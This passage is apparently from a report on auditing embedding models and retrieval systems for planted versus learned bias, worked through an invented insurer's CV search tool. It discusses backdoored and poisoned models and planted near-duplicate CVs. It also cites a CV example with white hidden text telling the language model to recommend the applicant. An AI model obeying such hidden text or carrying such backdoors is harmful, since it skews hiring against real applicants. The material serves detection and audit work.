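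Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker trains a model on a set S of examples, each labelled by whether it should activate the backdoor. If B checks whether the backdoor fires, then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a rule that predicts which inputs are triggers, and it is as accurate as the backdoor itself. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover an equally good rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training can't install it either.

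Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of numbers. For the easy rule, the attackers' models were right 86% to 94% of the time and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

In practice, getting the examples is difficult because a defender who has never seen the trigger can't label inputs by whether they contain it. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights or the program code, and anyone who publishes an embedding model can write either kind.

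### What each level of access allows

| Access | Added evidence | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Association tests, rankings of counterfactual pairs, and comparison with a parent if the system returns vectors | Rare triggers and the cause of any skew |
| Model weights and code | Differences from the parent's files, gradient-based trigger searches and trial fine-tuning | The purpose of a change, and carefully hidden backdoors |
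| Training data and history | The examples behind a skew, who supplied them and when | Anything missing from the records, or falsified in them |

An auditor who sees only outputs can establish that a service treats one firm differently from its peers. But the provider may change the model between tests, or return vectors that other software has altered. A system that returns only rankings gives the auditor less information, because a small shift in similarity is invisible unless it changes the order of the documents.

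An auditor who has the weights can test a fixed copy of the model as often as necessary. The auditor should also inspect the program code, because Briglia and colleagues hid their image-search backdoor there.

Training records offer the best chance of establishing intent. An innocent developer would have little reason to write contrast examples like those behind the Amazon preference. Training on a public benchmark's test data is weaker evidence of intent, because publishers with no interest in bias also want a higher rank.

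If the skew comes from ordinary text, an auditor can try to trace it to particular documents, as Brunet and colleagues did for GloVe. Records of who published those documents and when can then help the auditor distinguish real coverage from a campaign. Even if there was a campaign, the developer may have collected the documents without knowing about it.

A dishonest publisher can delete the poisoned examples or supply a clean dataset that never produced the model. An auditor with enough computing power can check for this by retraining from the disclosed records. If the retrained models consistently lack the skew, and the gap is well above the noise floor, the records are incomplete or wrong. A match is less conclusive, because the disclosed data may itself be poisoned. The auditor also needs to check the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor requires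 no change to the data or the algorithm. They suggest that the client could supply those numbers or the developer could prove they were chosen fairly.

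## How should an audit be run from start to finish?

Much of the evidence that helps separate planted skew from learned skew is easiest to get before a system goes live, including training records and clean copies for comparison. The insurer in the following example is invented, as are its data and results. It has offices in London and Dublin and keeps 40,000 job applications. It wants recruiters to type a job description and see the 20 closest applications, each with a short note written by a language model. A small company offers a fine-tuned version of a public embedding model that it says is better at matching CVs to jobs.

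### Recording where everything came from

The insurer downloads the fine-tuned model, gets the parent from its original publisher, and records a hash of every file, including the program code. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file almost certainly changes the string. If the hashes on the live server match the recorded ones, the insurer is running the files it tested. A match doesn't show that those files were clean to begin with.

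With a hosted model there are no files to hash. The insurer could instead save the vectors for a few hundred fixed texts and request them again every week. A change larger than rounding error would mean the provider had altered something.

The provenance record should also list the publisher, the parent's exact version, the training data the publisher claims to have used and the download date. For each application, the insurer keeps the original file, the upload time and the account that sent it.

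OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends similar records in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It advises operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, check stored documents for poisoning and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. An employer can't fully follow the advice on sources because job applications come from strangers, so the checks on content matter more. OWASP's example is a CV with white text on a white background that instructs the language model to recommend the applicant. The hidden text could also move the CV's embedding, so the insurer should extract and inspect each CV's text before embedding it.

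OWASP (2026) has since replaced the 2025 list. Vector and embedding weaknesses now rank ninth instead of eighth, with their "scope unchanged", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The new edition also maps its risks to frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which gives auditors standard names for threats such as data poisoning and model poisoning. The insurer can use the taxonomy to check that its plan covers each kind of attack, but it doesn't include a test procedure or a pass mark.

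### Choosing targets, baselines and a threshold

Before running any tests, the insurer writes down the five comparisons it will make: women with men, each of three ethnic minorities with the majority, and older applicants with younger ones. It will make each comparison for ten kinds of job, which gives 50 tests.

An attacker might instead have a commercial motive, such as keeping a rival's former staff out of the results or promoting one training company's certificates. The applications name about 5,000 employers, universities and training companies. The insurer will test a random sample of 300, plus any that someone has an obvious reason to target.

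The audit sets three baselines. For CVs that differ only in the applicant's group, the baseline is equal treatment. For changes made by fine-tuning, it is the parent model. For real searches, it is each group's share of suitable applicants whose identities the insurer has verified. Fixing these baselines in advance prevents anyone from later choosing one that gives a convenient answer.

The insurer also needs to decide how large a difference matters. In its store, similarity typically falls by 0.01 between the 18th and the 24th result, so a loss of 0.01 could push an applicant off the list of 20. The insurer therefore sets its threshold at 0.01.

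### How many test texts are enough?

The test CVs should be new and private, because an attacker can train a model to pass a published test. The insurer prepares two sets and keeps one in reserve to confirm any findings. The reserve set is especially important with a hosted model, because the provider sees every text the insurer submits.

The number of pairs needed for one test is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (SD / δ)²

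Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The value z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the accepted risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The value z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size δ. For 5% significance and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If SD is 0.05, as a small pilot might show, then

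n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.05 / 0.01)² ≈ 196

That is enough for one test. With 50 independent tests at 5% significance and no real skew, the insurer should expect 2.5 false alarms and has a 92% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1%. This raises z₁ to 3.29 and the number of pairs needed for each test to about 427.

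The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the insurer compares each CV with ten job descriptions, the ten differences will tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, they carry as much information as about 2.7 independent pairs (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). The insurer then needs 158 different CVs per test, or 1,580 comparisons. Dutta's police-report study treated such comparisons as independent.

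The insurer needs a different calculation for the 300 sampled employers, universities and training companies. If none of them shows skew, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the names are skewed. If the true share of skewed names were p, a random sample of 300 would miss them all with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. If each test detects a real skew only 80% of the time, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

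Even a 1% rate would mean 50 skewed names out of 5,000. The result doesn't show that any particular name outside the sample is free of skew, and an attacker doesn't choose a target at random. The insurer therefore tests its main rivals and the model publisher's other clients by name. It also uses the sealed texts to retest any name that looks skewed, because 300 tests at 5% significance would produce about 15 false alarms.

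The choice of measure can also affect an audit's result. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) tested six sets of word vectors for bias on six characteristics, including gender, ethnicity and disability. Word analogies revealed several biases, but the Word Embedding Association Test found no significant link between men and work or women and home. The researchers concluded that no single metric is likely to capture every aspect of bias and that auditors should assess it in the context where the vectors are used.

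The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published this work as research that sets no expectations for firms. It focuses on word vectors, while the insurer's model embeds whole documents. Its advice to combine measures still applies, so the insurer uses association tests, paired similarities and changes in rank.

### Testing the model before the store

The insurer runs the parent model and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, using a fixed collection of 2,000 checked CVs as the competing documents. It puts the two models' similarities on a common scale, then subtracts the parent model's gap from the fine-tuned model's gap for each pair.

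This comparison can need fewer pairs, because much of the variation between texts affects both models and cancels out. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 in each model and a correlation of 0.8 between models, the change from one model to the other has a standard deviation of

0.05 · √(2 · (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.032

Detecting a change of 0.01 then takes about 171 pairs per test, even with the correction for 50 tests.

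The insurer fine-tunes five copies of the parent on clean recruitment text to measure the ordinary variation between training runs. Five copies give only a rough estimate. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a new harmless copy's shift would fall within about three standard deviations of the five copies' average 95% of the time, using the standard deviation of those five shifts. The usual limit of two standard deviations would raise too many false alarms.

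Next, the insurer searches for triggers by adding each token in the model's vocabulary to a sample of queries. It should also add the tokens to the CVs, since applicants write those and could insert a trigger. With 30,000 tokens and 150 CVs of about 800 tokens each, the CV test means embedding 3.6 billion tokens. That would cost about $72 at $0.02 per million, the price Dutta gives for one hosted model. Trying every longer trigger remains infeasible. The insurer also runs 20,000 past queries. If it recognises no triggered results, fewer than about 1.5 in 10,000 ordinary queries are likely to contain a trigger.

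The insurer next checks the store by embedding all 40,000 applications again and comparing the results with the stored vectors. A sample of 300 could miss about 400 altered vectors, and checking everything costs about 64 cents at the same price. The insurer then looks for groups of nearly identical CVs, checks their upload records and repeats its searches on the live store.

Finally, the audit checks what recruiters see. In 358 of 400 pairs of CVs that differ only in gender, both versions reach the top 20 or both miss it. Only the man's version gets in 30 times, and only the woman's 12 times. The 358 ties don't show which gender is favoured, so the test uses the other 42 pairs. If gender made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. That is good evidence if this was the one shortlist test planned in advance, but not if it was the most striking result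 from 50 tests.

The insurer checks the language model's notes by giving it both versions of each CV directly and comparing the results. Any difference comes from the language model, because the retriever isn't used.

### Three patterns and what to do about them

The table shows how many percentage points a group's share of the top 20 is above or below its baseline. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

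| Applicants | Parent, test collection | Fine-tuned model, test collection | Fine-tuned model, live store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −6 | −5 | −6 |
| Former staff of a rival insurer | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Holders of one training company's certificate | 1 | 1 | 14 |

The skew against women is about the same in the parent and the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuning probably didn't cause it. The most likely source is the parent's ordinary training data, although someone could have tampered with the parent. Going back to the parent wouldn't help, so the insurer can either try to correct this model or look for a different public one. Switching could help because Jouanneau and colleagues found large differences between models in how gender wording affected rankings.

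Correcting the bias has drawbacks. Removing names and pronouns from CVs before embedding takes little computing time but leaves other clues to gender. Gonen and Goldberg showed that removing a bias direction hides some of the bias instead of eliminating it, and Dwyer and colleagues report that such techniques often lower a model's overall quality. The insurer could fine-tune the model to favour women by the same amount, as Kim and colleagues did to balance a chatbot's answers. Deliberately favouring one sex in recruitment may itself be unlawful, so the insurer would need legal advice first. After any correction, the insurer would have to repeat the audit.

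The skew against the rival's former staff appears only after fine-tuning. They make up 12% of suitable applicants but get 3% of the places. The five clean copies shifted by no more than a point in either direction, and the result also held on the sealed texts. This is strong evidence that something in the publisher's training caused the skew, but it doesn't prove intent. For instance, the training data might have come from a company that rarely hired from that rival.

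The insurer can reject the model without settling the question of intent. It can switch to the parent model or another fine-tuned version, but either way it has to embed every application again. For 40,000 applications, the computing cost is again about 64 cents. For 100 million documents of the same length, it would be $1,600, and a second set of 768-number vectors would take up about 307 gigabytes during the changeover. For a firm of the insurer's size, the staff time for a new round of tests and any loss of search quality matter more than the computing cost.

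The training company's advantage appears only on the live store. Its certificate holders are 8% of verified suitable applicants but get 22% of the places. According to the upload records, six accounts submitted 310 nearly identical CVs naming the company in four days. A recruitment drive at the company could also produce a sudden wave of applications, but they would probably come from hundreds of accounts and describe different people.

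The insurer should quarantine these CVs and check them by hand, which would take about 26 hours at five minutes each. Deleting them immediately would be quicker, but it would destroy evidence and might reject a real applicant. Replacing the model or embedding the CVs again would not remove them, because their vectors match their text. Testing with counterfactual pairs could easily miss this attack, since the planted CVs can push both versions of a test CV off the list and leave no gap between the two.

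Testing the parent model on the live store can also help expose an attack that, like BiasRAG, combines an altered model with planted documents. The insurer should suspect such a combination if the fine-tuned model shows a skew on the live store, but the parent shows none there and the fine-tuned model shows none on the test collection. This extra test requires a second set of vectors for the store, which costs another 64 cents.

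### Reporting the uncertainty

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no skew. Suppose 196 pairs give an average difference of 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.003 to 0.011. The true difference could be zero, or it could exceed the insurer's threshold of 0.01. The insurer should report this as inconclusive and add pairs if the decision depends on it. If the whole interval lay between −0.01 and 0.01, the insurer could report that any difference was probably too small to matter.

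The report should list the file hashes, the date, every planned test and its result, including unremarkable results, and the smallest difference each test could reliably detect. It should also state what the insurer did not test, such as triggers longer than one token or CVs in other languages. Its conclusions should be specific enough for others to check, such as "We found no average difference above 0.01 in these 50 comparisons" rather than "the model is unbiased."

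The findings apply to one set of files and one state of the store. A new version of the model requires a new audit. New applications arrive every day, so the insurer should repeat the checks on the store regularly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For the Dublin office, the search tool would almost certainly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that searches CV databases and generates a shortlist. Software that only organises CVs for recruiters to search is exempt, but the insurer's tool also ranks applicants. According to *Employment Spotlight*, law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, having a recruiter review the results would not be enough to change the classification.

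As of December 2026, the main high-risk requirements don't yet apply to recruitment tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes them apply from 2 December 2027. If a private firm's system is already in use by then, the rules cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the embedding model could arguably count as such a change.

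The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be examined for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It also requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. If developing a system involves no training of AI models, these duties cover only the testing data. It's unclear whether that limit would apply to an insurer that downloads a trained model and does no training itself.

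The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers attacks. High-risk systems must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to the manipulation of pre-trained components (model poisoning). The skew against the rival's former staff might fall outside Article 10, because a former employer is not usually a protected characteristic, but Article 15 could still apply if someone planted the skew.

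Testing real shortlists for ethnic bias requires sensitive personal data. The new *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), already in force, lets a firm use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and the firm must delete the data once the bias is corrected. Invented CVs are synthetic, so the insurer can run most of its audit without this permission. The article also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make it hard to hire an outside auditor for the rest.

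The Act doesn't give the insurer a ready-made test method. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament has since updated.

The amended Article 25 may help establish the model's provenance, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models, and a fine-tuned embedding model may well qualify. The insurer should therefore ask for the training records before it adopts the model, while it can still choose another.
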